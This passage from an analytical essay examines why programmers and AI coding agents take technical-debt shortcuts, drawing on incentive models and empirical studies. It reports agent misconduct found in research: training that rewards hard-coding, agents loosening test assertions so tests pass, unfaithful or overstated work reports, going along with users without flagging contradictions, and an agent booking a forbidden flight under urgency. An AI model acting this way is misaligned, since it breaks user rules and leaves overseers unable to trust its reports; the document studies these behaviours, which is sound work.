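To make sound work the better choice, review must raise $p$ above 0.2, ownership must raise $C$ above 60, or slack must bring $q$ below 0.3. Austin's aggressive deadlines change both $q$ and $D$. If they raise $q$ to 0.9, sound work is the better choice only if $D$ falls below 3.3, about a third of its earlier value.

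The inequality expresses premise 2 by leaving out the team's loss. Over twenty changes, the hard-coded euro takes the team seven days more than a sound module would, but this affects the programmer only if someone might trace it to her. Penalties can also deter good shortcuts. A $C$ of 80 would deter her from hard-coding the euro even in a prototype that the team intends to throw away, where the shortcut is the right decision.

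Jones concludes that Austin's analysis has no practical use, because nobody can estimate its values reasonably well. This rule has the same problem, so it can show the direction of a remedy's effect but not whether the effect is large enough. Jones also doubts that managers can simply stop penalizing lateness. If they did, developers might always ask for more time, and the more capable ones would have a reason to deliver early instead.

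### What sprints count

In Austin's model, each developer does not know the other's deadline. Basten and colleagues suspect that the model fits less well where team members talk constantly, as in most teams that work in sprints. Such teams have a different incentive problem, which comes from how they measure progress.

Many software teams estimate the size of tasks relative to one another in story points. A team's velocity is the number of points it completes in a sprint. Velocity helps with planning, since a team that finished 20 points in the last sprint should not promise 40 in the next. When a manager ranks teams by velocity or asks for a higher figure each quarter, it becomes a target and is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

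Suppose a team completes 20 points in a sprint of ten working days, or two points a day. It earns the same points for the payment module whether the work takes two days or five, so taking a shortcut and finishing in two leaves three days to earn six more points. The shortcut slows later work, but this is hard to see in the team's velocity. A change to the module that would have taken one day and earned two points now takes a day and a half, and the team, having learned that payment changes are slow, estimates it at three points. In a sprint spent entirely on such changes, the team still completes 20 points, but it makes fewer than seven changes instead of ten. The manager's velocity graph doesn't show this slowdown, but it does show a drop of eight points if the team later spends four days of a sprint removing the shortcut and awards itself no points for the work.

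Evidence that sprints cause debt in this way is thin. Everlaw's *How Sprinting Slows You Down* is one company's opinion of its own methods. It argues that sprints encourage developers to commit "substandard, myopic code to stay on schedule", and that a company gets more features in the same time if it does not promise customers delivery dates.

### Rewards for keeping debt low

If programmers neglect the extra work their shortcuts cause later because nobody judges them on it, companies could start judging them on it, but few do. *The use of incentives to promote technical debt management* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2022) reports a survey of 258 practitioners, mostly from seven Scandinavian companies, and group interviews with 32 of them. Only 14.3% agreed, even somewhat, that their company explicitly rewarded them or their team for keeping debt down, and 100 respondents strongly disagreed.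 Encouragement without a reward was more common, at 60.3%. All seven companies had declared that they wanted to reduce debt, so these figures may be higher than in the industry as a whole.

Bonuses often encourage shortcuts. Besker and colleagues note that software projects typically reward managers for a high profit margin or for staying within budget, and they found no earlier research on incentive schemes for developers, testers or architects. In their survey of 26 managers and 46 technical staff at one very large company, managers and teams had different impressions of when and how managers encouraged work on technical debt. A manager may believe she encourages repairs when her team remembers hearing only about delivery dates.

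All the interviewees thought encouragement was highly effective. Besker and colleagues conclude that such a strategy can significantly affect the amount of debt, but their evidence is what practitioners told them. They also describe Wang and Zhang's study of a company that fined developers for unsuccessful submissions. The fines reduced defects in daily coding but did not get the best work out of the programmers.

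Besker's doctoral thesis *Technical Debt* (2020) reports that developers estimate they waste 23% of their working time on technical debt. This is still consistent with premise 2, because most of that waste comes from old shortcuts or ones other people took. A programmer who avoids a shortcut today mostly saves her colleagues' time rather than her own.

*Gamification* (Foucault, Storey and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest thing to a trial of incentives, at Pôle Emploi, the French employment agency. One of the agency's central applications had 550,000 lines of code, in which SonarQube had found over 15,000 code smells. It estimated that removing them would take 2,000 working days. Fixing them was dull, and with so many already there, one more made little difference. The researchers added a game to Themis, a commercial tool that detects which developer's change introduced or removed a flaw.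 Developers gained points for removing flaws and lost them for adding flaws. A leaderboard ranked the developers, and scores reset every three-week sprint.

In terms of the inequality, Themis raises $p$ to nearly 1 for every flaw its rules cover and keeps $C$ small. One developer wrote that the team created less debt because others could see it on the leaderboard. Another said that the ranking helped decide who would bring the chocolate croissants at the end of the sprint. After three months, all three managers and eight of the 14 developers answered a questionnaire, and all 11 credited Themis with some positive effect on debt.

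Some developers still had doubts. One thought it a pity that anyone should need points to code properly. Another saw no increase in repair work, and complained that some colleagues tidied classes (units of code) that nobody changed, just to win points, while they had other work waiting. Debt in code that nobody changes incurs no interest, so those repairs probably saved the agency nothing. Managers called such cases incidental. Developers also lost points for debt that the team had taken on for good reasons, and some dealt with this by waiting for the next reset.

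The study does not reliably measure the effect. Debt fell steadily, but the agency moved to new servers and changed SonarQube's settings during the same period, and there was no comparison team without the game. One of the researchers worked for the company that sells Themis, and six developers did not answer.

A manager told the researchers that Themis offered nothing to the experienced developers who cared most about avoiding debt. Developers evidently differ in how much they care about sound work when nobody is scoring it. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner (2023), in *The Type to Take Out a Loan*, compared the personality questionnaires of 19 open-source developers with 2,145 changes they had made. Conscientious developers added less debt, as did those most concerned with avoiding losses. So did emotionally stable developers and those open to new experience, although Graf-Vlachy and Wagner had predicted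 the opposite for both. Only 19 of the 1,555 developers they emailed ended up in the sample, which is too small to be strong evidence, but they also cite larger studies in which individual developers differed substantially in how much debt they left behind.

Adding one term to the inequality can account for such differences. If leaving bad code would bother the programmer by 4 on the same scale, the total penalty for the shortcut is 7 and she does sound work, even though her chance of getting caught is still 10%. Austin's developers also care about quality, through $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Other people's judgment is therefore one of several influences on deliberate shortcuts. The inequality does not apply to inadvertent shortcuts, because the programmer never makes the comparison.

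### The same terms for an agent

The four terms mean something different for a coding agent, and their meanings also depend on whether the agent is deployed or still in training.

| Term | Programmer at work | Agent at work | Agent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that someone traces the shortcut to her | High, if the team labels the agent's changes | Chance that the scoring detects the shortcut |
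| $C$ | Lost reputation, repair work | Nothing | Points deducted |
| $q$ | Chance that sound work is late | Chance that sound work exceeds a limit on steps or spending | Chance that sound work fails or exceeds the limit |
| $D$ | Lost standing | Nothing | Points lost |

At work, both $C$ and $D$ are zero for the agent, because it has no salary, promotion or half days of its own to lose. The inequality becomes 0 < 0, which is false for every shortcut, so it gives the agent no reason to take one, but no reason to do sound work either. Raising $p$ through review doesn't help, because $p$ is multiplied by zero. Workplace rewards and penalties therefore can't explain why an agent would hard-code the euro.

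Rewards did shape the agent earlier, during training. Most coding agents go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works. A company may use records of that work to train a later version, but the agent that wrote the payment module neither gains nor loses from this.

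Suppose a training task awards one point if all tests pass, and the tests only check whether a customer can pay in euros. A quick solution that hard-codes the euro always passes. The sound solution passes in 70% of attempts, because in the rest the model reaches its step limit first. The quick solution therefore averages 1 point and the sound one 0.7, so training favours hard-coding. If the scoring also deducted half a point whenever it detected hard-coding, it would have to detect more than 60% of cases for the sound solution to score higher on average. The model doesn't have to compare the two solutions to learn the shortcut, since training reinforces whatever scored well.

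If both solutions always passed, the score would favour neither, and the agent's habits would have to come from somewhere else. Models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, some of it under deadline pressure, so an agent could reproduce human shortcuts even if no reward ever favoured them.

The makers of an agent could include later work in the score. They could have the model build the payment module and then make ten further changes to the same code, and score it on the total effort. The half days of extra work would then count against hard-coding the euro, much as they do for a programmer who will maintain the module herself. Scoring the code with static analysis would take fewer resources but be easier to exploit. Foucault and colleagues illustrate the settings of Themis with a rule that awards ten points for removing a certain flaw and deducts five for adding it. Anyone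 who added the flaw and then removed it would gain five points. The team at Pôle Emploi had a say in the scoring and chose to give developers no net gain for repairing their own mistakes. No such sense of fair play restrains a model in training unless earlier training has instilled one.

Premise 3 thus holds in a limited sense. If the scoring ignored later changes, the agent was judged with the same gap as the programmer while it learned to program. But a programmer who moves to a company that judges her on maintenance can adapt, whereas the agent's parameters stay the same when the company changes what it judges. Text, such as a sentence about a deadline or a strict reviewer, can still influence the agent, and experiments can measure how much. Such text works as an instruction or a cue, with no penalty behind it.

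Workplace incentives do affect the person who decides whether to merge the agent's code. She has a deadline, a reputation and a manager, so the inequality applies to her, but using an agent may change its values. If colleagues blame the tool for a bad module, her penalty for getting caught might be 10 instead of 30. If review raised $p$ to 0.3, her expected penalty for the shortcut would then be only 3, against 6 for the risk of missing the deadline, and she would merge the hard-coded euro.

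## Comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts

The inequality applies only to a programmer who knows that she is taking a shortcut, and finished code rarely shows whether she knew. Sometimes, though, she leaves a comment saying so. She might write "TODO: other currencies" above the first calculation in the payment module. A shortcut marked this way is called self-admitted technical debt.

A programmer's comment admitting to a shortcut is evidence that she recognised it, and it also warns whoever changes the code next. An agent's comment is just as useful as a warning, but it may be weaker evidence of what the agent had worked out. Models learn from code full of TODO comments, so an agent may write one simply because similar code usually has one.

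Such a warning can save a lot of time. Each change to the payment module takes an extra half day, partly because someone has to find the places where the code assumes euros. Suppose a comment listing those places halves the extra work. The extra work then cancels out the time the shortcut saved after twelve changes instead of six. If removing the shortcut still takes 4 days, it saves time only if the team expects more than sixteen further changes, instead of eight. A good comment therefore reduces the extra work the debt causes and gives the team less reason to repay it.

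### How often programmers admit to debt

Potdar and Shihab were the first to search code comments for admitted technical debt, and they found no link between it and time pressure. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that Potdar and Shihab read 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and listed 62 phrases that signal debt, from "fixme" and "hack" to "hope everything will work". Between 2.4% and 31% of files contained admitted debt, depending on the project.

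Experienced developers introduced most of the shortcuts that programmers admit to in comments. They may get the harder tasks, but they may also be better at recognising their own shortcuts. If so, comments undercount beginners' shortcuts, because beginners recognise fewer of them.

Searching for phrases is easy to repeat but crude. Bavota and Russo used the same list on 159 projects and found that over 25% of the comments it picked out did not admit debt. It also seems to miss a great many that do. Sierra and colleagues report a benchmark in which the list scored 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a classifier trained on hand-labelled comments scored 0.737. The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of flagged comments that really admit debt, with recall $R$, the share of all such comments that the method finds:

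$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With a precision of 75%, a score of 0.123 implies a recall of about 7%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different projects. Reading comments by hand gives a better idea of how common admissions are. Maldonado and Shihab read 33,093 comments from five other projects and found that 2,457 (7.4%) admitted debt, most often in the design of the code.

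### What becomes of the comments

Three studies measured how many of these admissions later disappear from the code. Muse and colleagues report the figures from Potdar and Shihab's study, and Sierra and colleagues report those from the other two.

| Study | Projects | Admissions removed | Removed by the person who introduced them | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 4 | 26.3–63.5% | – | – |
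| Bavota and Russo | 159 | 57% | 63% of removals | Over 1,000 commits on average |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 40.5–90.6% | 54.5% of removals on average | Median of 18–172 days |

Later papers disagree about the survival times in the last row. Muse and colleagues give 82 to 613 days as the median and 18 to 173 as the average, while *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) gives 82 to 613 as the average. The abstract of the original paper, *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, gives a median of 18 to 172 days, so Muse and colleagues seem to have swapped the two. One would expect an average several times the median if most comments are removed within weeks or months and a few stay for years. Maldonado and colleagues mention earlier findings of admitted debt that had stayed in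 a project for more than ten years.

A comment admitting a shortcut can disappear without anyone repairing the code. In *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) checked what happened to the method (a named block of code) that each comment belonged to in the five projects in Maldonado's data. Their totals across the five projects are as follows.

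| What happened to the code | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Someone deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed as it was | 176 | 10% |
| Someone changed the method | 779 | 46% |

In the first two rows, the comment probably disappeared only because the code around it did. The abstract gives the share of such cases as 20 to 50%, but the counts give a range of 26 to 60% across projects, and Sierra and colleagues also report 25 to 60%. *Wait For It* (2019) examined a random sample of 335 commits from the same data and found that nobody had dealt with the debt in 58% of cases, compared with 54% for the first three rows of the table.

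Combining the studies gives a rough estimate of how often programmers repair the debt they admit to. If 57% of admissions disappear, and someone changed the method in 46% of those cases, then about 26% of admissions disappear along with a change to the method. The share actually repaired may be lower, since a programmer can change a method for some other reason. Programmers acknowledged only about 8% of the removals in their commit messages, the short notes they attach to their commits. The 14 developers in Maldonado's survey said they mostly removed debt while fixing bugs or adding features, but Zampetti and colleagues could link only 4.6% of the commits to a bug fix.

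Deletion is sometimes the best outcome. If the shop abandons the payment module, the hard-coded euro goes with it and nobody has to spend the 4 days fixing it. The comments that remain are more of a concern, because Bavota and Russo found that developers add admitted debt faster than they deal with it, so it grows over a project's life.

It is less clear how much harm admitted debt does. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) points out that researchers have largely assumed the harm, and that the few studies to test for it found no concrete evidence. One of these, by Wehaibi and colleagues, compared files with and without admitted debt in five projects and found no clear relation to defects. It did find that changes involving admitted debt were harder to make, by four measures. This second result is more relevant, because technical debt by definition makes changes harder but need not cause defects.

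The share of admissions removed by the programmers who wrote them matters for agents. Maldonado and colleagues also found that admissions last longer when someone else has to remove them. The person who wrote a TODO remembers what she meant by it and may have planned to finish the job the next week. An agent that starts each task afresh has no such memory, so all its comments would have to wait for somebody else unless the team gives it another record of unfinished work.

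### What an admission costs its author

A comment in the code makes a shortcut easy to trace. In the earlier example, the programmer had a 10% chance of losing 30 for the shortcut, an expected penalty of 3. A comment raises that chance to nearly 100%, so if she considers penalties alone, she should mark the shortcut only if admitting it reduces her loss from 30 to less than 3.

Vassallo and colleagues surveyed developers of financial systems, and 88% said that they annotate code that someone should fix later. Kashiwa, Nishikawa and colleagues studied how reviewers handle such annotations in *An Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Modern Code Review* (2022). They took 156,372 review records from two large projects, OpenStack and Qt, and used a trained classifier to find those in which any version of the change added an admission of a shortcut.

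| | OpenStack, with admission | OpenStack, without | Qt, with admission | Qt, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 68.0% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| Median number of versions submitted | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Reviewers accepted most changes in which programmers admitted debt, so admitting it is not very risky, though it may mean some extra work. The difference in the number of versions probably overstates that extra work. Changes that contain shortcuts may be harder to begin with, and a change that goes through five versions has more chances to pick up a comment admitting a shortcut than one that goes through two.

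Authors added many of the comments during review, after first submitting the change (47.7% in OpenStack and 27.7% in Qt). Reviewers had asked for about a fifth of all admissions. In one case a reviewer asked for a comment, the author wrote it, and the team merged the change with the debt still in place. Such a comment shows that the reviewer recognised the shortcut, but the author may have learned of it from the reviewer.

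### Admissions about code that a model wrote

Programmers also write such comments about code that came from a language model. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub for comments that mention an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They found 6,540 distinct comments from November 2022 to July 2025, of which 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. They discarded 15 that did not concern AI or debt, sorted the other 81 by type, and compared each type's share with its share in Maldonado's hand-labelled comments from before language models.

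| Type of debt | Comments | Share | Share in the older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: poor structure or a temporary workaround | 33 | 41% | 72% |
| Requirement: unfinished code | 17 | 21% | 14% |
| Test: missing tests or checks | 17 | 21% | 2% |
| Defect: a known bug | 11 | 14% | |
| Documentation: missing or doubtful explanations | 3 | 4% | |

Al Mujahid and Imran infer that people who use these tools get a first structure quickly and put off completing and checking it. The large share of test debt fits this inference, but they call their findings, based on 81 comments, exploratory. The keyword search may account for part of the difference from the older data. Programmers often use TODO for unfinished work, such as tests, whereas the older data include admissions without any keyword, such as "Bug in the above method".

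The study also can't show whether AI-written code contains more debt than other code, because it covers only cases in which someone mentioned the tool. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* and similar studies use static analysis instead.

"Self-admitted" does not quite fit most of these comments, because Al Mujahid and Imran treat them as written by developers, about code the developers did not write. In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer doubted the code without naming a definite fault. One of these developers kept a text-matching function that Copilot had suggested and admitted having "no clue" what the expression in it did. In 22 comments, the developer blamed the model for an actual problem, such as code that crashed. Another 19 described using the model to reduce debt, for instance by writing missing tests.

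The 34 doubtful comments don't fit neatly into either the deliberate or the inadvertent column of Fowler's quadrant. The commenter deliberately took a shortcut by not checking the code, but she doesn't know whether the code itself contains one. If it does, the model may have introduced it inadvertently.

### Whether agents disclose their own shortcuts

An agent can disclose a shortcut in a code comment, a commit message or its final report. Two recent studies examine final reports but not code comments, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether an agent would mark the hard-coded euro with a comment.

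In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They compared 435 reports by the agents with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because nobody had run a test.

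To find out what such claims look like, they studied a separate set in which a user had challenged the agent and it had conceded the point. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the 339 claims they could classify. In one session, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. When the same errors came back and the user objected, the agent found that its routine discarded every instruction for creating a table. Its admission shows that it could find the fault once prompted, but not that it knew of the fault when it wrote the report.

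Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out these cases. The 37% doesn't measure how often agents conceal shortcuts, because a report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a shortcut. For example, an agent could truthfully report that "customers can now pay in euros" without mentioning that the payment module is hard-coded. A long report with one wrong detail also counts as unfaithful, even if it lists every shortcut.

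Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested shortcuts more directly by giving 14 combinations of model and agent software small code bases with a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

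Twelve runs are too few to rule out a sizeable problem. An agent that did this 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing it in any of twelve independent runs. The tasks were also small, with one-line instructions, whereas the sessions in SWE-chat were real work. This may explain some of the gap between Parikh's result and the 37%, and so may the fact that Yang and colleagues counted every kind of unsupported claim.

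The agents differed much more when the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. In six such replies, Codex always went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never went along without mentioning it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to mention the contradiction in three of six replies when running in Gemini CLI, and never mentioned it when running in OpenCode. A comparable case for the payment module would be a user who says that the shop will only ever need euros, when a planning document in the code base lists Swiss francs for next year. The agent has the relevant information, but whether it tells the user depends on the agent and the software it runs in.

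Training could make agents less forthcoming. Suppose the model scoring an agent's work gives 1 point to a report that calls the payment module complete, and 0.8 to a report on identical code that adds "only euros are supported". The agent would learn to leave out the limitation. Yang and colleagues raise this worry, and cite a system trained to simulate an agent's environment that learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores rose without a gain in accuracy. How far this happens depends on the scoring. In another test they cite, persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of the time against a strong model.

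Teams can also ask agents to disclose their shortcuts. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of pull requests on GitHub, found that when reviewers rejected an agent's change for its design, the change often came with no explanation of that design. It recommends attaching a "confidence card" to each change, listing the agent's plan, its main assumptions, the alternatives considered and any known unhandled cases. The payment module's card would list the assumption that all sales are in euros, but only if the agent had identified it as an assumption.

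### Three versions of the payment module

Suppose three programmers each give a team the same payment module, with the currency hard-coded. The first knew this would cause problems later and marked the shortcut with a comment. The second also knew but said nothing. The third did not realize it was a shortcut, perhaps because every payment module she had worked on used a single currency. All three versions pass the same tests, but the remedies do not work equally well for them.

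| | Known and marked | Known and unmarked | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code review** | The reviewer can decide whether the shortcut is acceptable. | The reviewer has to spot it, or get the author to mention it. | The reviewer has to spot it. |
| **Code ownership** | The owner can choose when to repair it. | An author who will own the module has a reason to avoid the shortcut. | The owner finds out when later changes take longer than they should. |
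| **Refactoring budget** | The comment puts the repair on the list. | Nobody schedules the repair until someone finds the problem. | Nobody schedules the repair until someone finds the problem. |

Shortcuts marked with a comment are the easiest to deal with, and mainly need someone's time. If a comment halves the extra work a shortcut adds to each change, and the team expects thirty more changes, removing the shortcut takes 4 days and saves 7.5. Perhaps a quarter of these comments lead to a change in the code, so a team that relies on TODO comments without setting time aside should expect most of them to stay or to disappear without the shortcut being fixed. This holds whether a person or an agent wrote the comment.

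For human programmers who know about a shortcut and keep quiet, incentives matter most. Owning the code gives them more to lose, and an honest TODO is easier to write when reviewers never punish it. A deployed agent has nothing to lose either way, so a team can only instruct it to list its shortcuts or use a model whose training rewarded doing so. The agent's records can help uncover what it left out. If they show that it read the plan for Swiss francs before it hard-coded the euro, it had the information it needed to mention the problem. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with such records, and it agreed closely with their labels (an F1 of 0.93, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports). However, it checks only the claims a report makes, so it could miss a shortcut that the report never mentions.

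Programmers and agents can't admit to shortcuts they haven't recognised, whatever their incentives or instructions. An agent told to list its shortcuts would leave out the euro without intending to deceive, and might add harmless items to have something to report. Someone or something else has to find the shortcuts it missed. Zampetti and colleagues built a tool, TEDIOuS, that uses the structure of the code to recommend where a developer should admit design debt. About two thirds of its recommendations were right, and it found 55% of the admitted debt. It learned from places where people had written comments, so it may do worse on shortcuts that people overlook. A colleague who knows that the shop is about to open in Switzerland would see the problem at once, and the programmer she tells will probably not make the same mistake again. An agent whose parameters stay fixed will remember it next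 time only if someone writes it down where the agent will read it.

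## What counts as a deadline for an AI agent

According to Premise 3, coding agents resemble hurried programmers in one respect: nobody judges either of them on the extra work their code causes later. Picturing an agent racing against a deadline makes the resemblance easy to accept, but a deadline affects a programmer in several ways. It limits the hours she can spend on the payment module. It makes her feel hurried, because her manager keeps asking and she can see Friday coming. It also sets when her manager judges the module, and afterwards the extra half days may fall on someone else.

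For an AI agent, a limit, urgency and the end of a task can come separately. The software that runs an agent can stop it after a set time, number of steps or number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A user can call a task urgent without setting any limit. Every task also ends, urgent or not, and nothing that happens to the code afterward affects the agent. Any of these might act as a deadline, depending on whether the agent knows about it and whether it makes the agent's code worse.

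### Limits on time, steps and tokens

A programmer can see that a sound module won't be finished by Friday and drop something to save time. An agent knows the time only if it appears in the text it reads. If the software doesn't report the time and the agent doesn't look it up, the agent works the same way for the first five minutes whether its limit is five minutes or ten. Such a limit can cut the work off, but it can't make the agent choose a quicker, worse solution to finish in time.

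A time limit can fill a code base with shortcuts even if the agent can't see it. Suppose an agent hard-codes the euro as the currency in six runs out of ten, which takes four minutes per run, and builds the module soundly in the other four, which takes nine. With a ten-minute limit, the team gets ten modules, six of them hard-coded. With a five-minute limit, it gets six modules, all hard-coded, and four runs that produce nothing. If the team restarts those four until they deliver, all ten modules end up hard-coded. The agent works the same way under both limits, but only the quick solutions finish within the shorter one.

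In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under limits of 60, 300 and 600 seconds per task. The tasks involved mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system that a test can't conveniently use, such as a bank's server. In their example, a payment service may contact the bank up to three times if the connection times out. The mock bank times out on the first attempt and approves the charge on the second, and the test checks that the service contacted the bank exactly twice. A faulty service that kept trying after the approval would make a third call. The payment would still succeed, so the test can only catch the fault by counting the calls.

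The 165 tasks came from real Java and Python projects. For each task, the agent had to write the mocks, their responses and the checks on how the program used them. Ning and colleagues compared three agent programs, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, against the same model answering once without tools. These are the shares of tests that passed when the agents had 300 seconds.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
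| **Model answering once** | 44.1% | 86.5% |
| **Claude Code** | 71.2% | 79.2% |
| **OpenCode** | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| **mini-SWE-agent** | 88.7% | 96.0% |

Nearly all the agents' remaining failures were timeouts. The software saved a version of the tests only once they all passed. When time ran out, it returned the last saved version, or nothing if there was none. Partly because of this rule, the tests the agents delivered almost always passed. Claude Code delivered nothing for about 29% of the Java tasks, compared with 11% for mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program with the same model and the same time limit. So the harm a time limit does depends heavily on how the software uses the time. In Python, two of the agent programs did worse than the model answering once, although their results varied a good deal between runs.

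Work cut off in this way causes little technical debt, because a team notices at once that the payment module is missing. This depends on the rule about saving. If the software instead handed over whatever the agent had written when time ran out, it might deliver a module in which half the calculations accept any currency and the other half still assume euros.

The agents did cut corners by writing tests that passed but checked less than they should. Ning and colleagues compared the generated tests with reference tests that developers had written or extended. In Python, 54% of the responses that agents gave their mocks matched the reference, compared with 66% when the same model answered once. This measure counts only what the agents wrote, so undelivered work is unlikely to explain the gap. In a task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system, the reference test required exactly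 two calls to a function. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed but could no longer detect a third call.

A loosened check is technical debt, like a missing test, but the time limit doesn't seem to have caused it. With more time, the agents finished more tasks, up to a point, but the tests they wrote were no more faithful to the reference. If the agents had only had time for quick, careless solutions, extra time should have allowed better ones. Models that answered once, without a time limit, also loosened checks. When they were unsure what value a program would pass to the mock, they often wrote checks that accepted any value.

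An agent that can read a countdown might behave differently depending on how much time is left. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the same task with different countdowns and comparing what it does long before any of them runs out. If it skips tests in the second minute when it has five minutes left, but writes them when it has fifty, it is responding to the deadline as a programmer would. Comparing only the finished code would not separate this response from the effect of stopping the run early.

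A longer run doesn't always help either. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, lengthened travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, with nobody correcting the agent along the way. In another version, tools sometimes failed or returned incomplete results. Both changes made agents satisfy fewer constraints, although nobody had told them to hurry. The drop was larger for users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. Longer tasks aren't the same as more time for a given task, but they show that an agent that works for longer has more chances to lose track of what the user asked for. Programmers with a slack schedule don't have this problem to the same degree.

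### Urgency in the instructions

An agent always sees an urgent message, unlike a hidden clock, because the message is part of the text it reads. The message doesn't expose the agent to any real loss, but its wording could still change the code the agent writes, because models learn from text in which urgent or threatening language is often followed by a certain kind of reply.

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, looked for such an effect. They wrote prompts for seven tactics from a list of ways people influence others at work, including pressure, flattery, appeals to friendship and promises of credit. They used two versions of the pressure prompt and added a neutral prompt, for nine in all. They put each prompt before the same programming tasks, collected about 180,000 answers from five language models, and checked them with tests and static analysis.

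The pressure prompt orders the model to do the task, says that the user will be watching, and threatens "very negative consequences" unless the work meets the highest possible standard. The other version mentions a review afterwards instead of the user watching. Deaconu and colleagues describe such prompts as emphasising urgency, but neither mentions a date, a time limit or any need for speed. A greater chance of being caught cutting corners, and a heavier penalty for it, would both give a programmer more reason to do sound work.

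The models did worse instead. On one set of tasks, LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 short puzzles like those in programming competitions, they gave correct solutions less often with the pressure prompt (p = 0.002) and with the prompt that announced a review (p = 0.03) than with the neutral prompt. In one puzzle, the program had to split a string into dictionary words with as few leftover characters as possible. With the neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 wrote a correct and well-explained solution. With the pressure prompt, its solution was shorter, had little explanation, and used incorrect logic.

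The effects on correctness were small. Deaconu and colleagues report differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small). If about half the neutral solutions were correct, the largest difference would mean a drop of roughly 12 percentage points. The choice of prompt explained about 1.5% of the variation in correctness that other factors didn't account for. Pressure also led to more low-severity security warnings (p < 0.001, d up to 0.30) and fewer comments.

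Measures of maintainability, which are closest to technical debt, hardly changed. The choice of prompt had no significant overall effect on the maintainability index (p = 0.89), a score that combines code length, complexity and comment density, or on complexity alone (p = 0.92). These results are little evidence about whether pressure leads to shortcuts like the hard-coded euro in the payment module, which would barely affect the index. A module that writes "EUR" into ten calculations has about the same length, complexity and number of comments as one that passes the currency in as a value. Deaconu and colleagues also warn that scores designed for large programs can be unreliable for short snippets.

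The other set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, should be a better guide to everyday programming because models have to fix real bugs in open-source projects. On these tasks, the prompt had no significant overall effect on correctness (p = 0.45), maintainability (p = 0.45) or security warnings (p = 0.60). The only difference that stood out was somewhat more code under pressure (p = 0.0025, d = 0.21). But a small effect would have been hard to detect, because scores changed by about 27% on average from one run to the next, compared with about 1% on the puzzles, and the researchers measured maintainability only for fixes that worked.

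The choice of models also limits the result. Four of the five were versions of Meta's Llama or derived from it, and the other was Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode switched off. All five had open weights, as Deaconu and colleagues left out commercial models because of cost and reproducibility. Each model also answered in one go. A coding agent that runs the tests would probably have found the faulty puzzle solution and tried again, so the loss of correctness might be smaller for agents, though running the tests wouldn't catch a shortcut that passes them.

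Deaconu and colleagues point out that pressure is counterproductive for people too, citing a meta-analysis of 49 samples by Lee and colleagues in which pressure at work was associated with worse results. But the same meta-analysis found that rational persuasion, inspiring appeals and flattery were associated with better results, and none of these made the models significantly more accurate than the neutral prompt. The models resembled people only in their reaction to threats, and the cause could be different. A person may resent a threat and put in less effort. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that for models, coercive language may simply be associated with short, task-focused replies in the training text, and they expressly don't claim that a model experiences pressure.

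### Urgency when the rules rule out success

A real deadline is worst when sound work can't meet it, as with the unrealistic deadlines in Austin's model. After their preliminary study, Jiang and Tang put agents in a similar position by combining urgent requests with strict rules in travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and a medical scenario. In some cases, no plan could satisfy both the request and the rules, so the right answer was to refuse and explain why.

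In one scenario, a user had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, and a rule prohibited air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying several alternatives, it reasoned that the user's need was urgent and booked a flight "as an exception". When Jiang and Tang removed only the signs of urgency, the agent apologised and said that no permitted route was available. This comparison isolates urgency better than their main experiment does, but it is a single illustrative case.

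The main experiment measured the share of applicable rules each agent followed, averaged over its steps, and how often it succeeded. The last column shows results for pressure isolation, Jiang and Tang's term for a setup in which the agent's planner no longer receives signs of urgency or deals directly with failing tools.

| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure | Rules followed under high pressure, with isolation |
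|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 | – |
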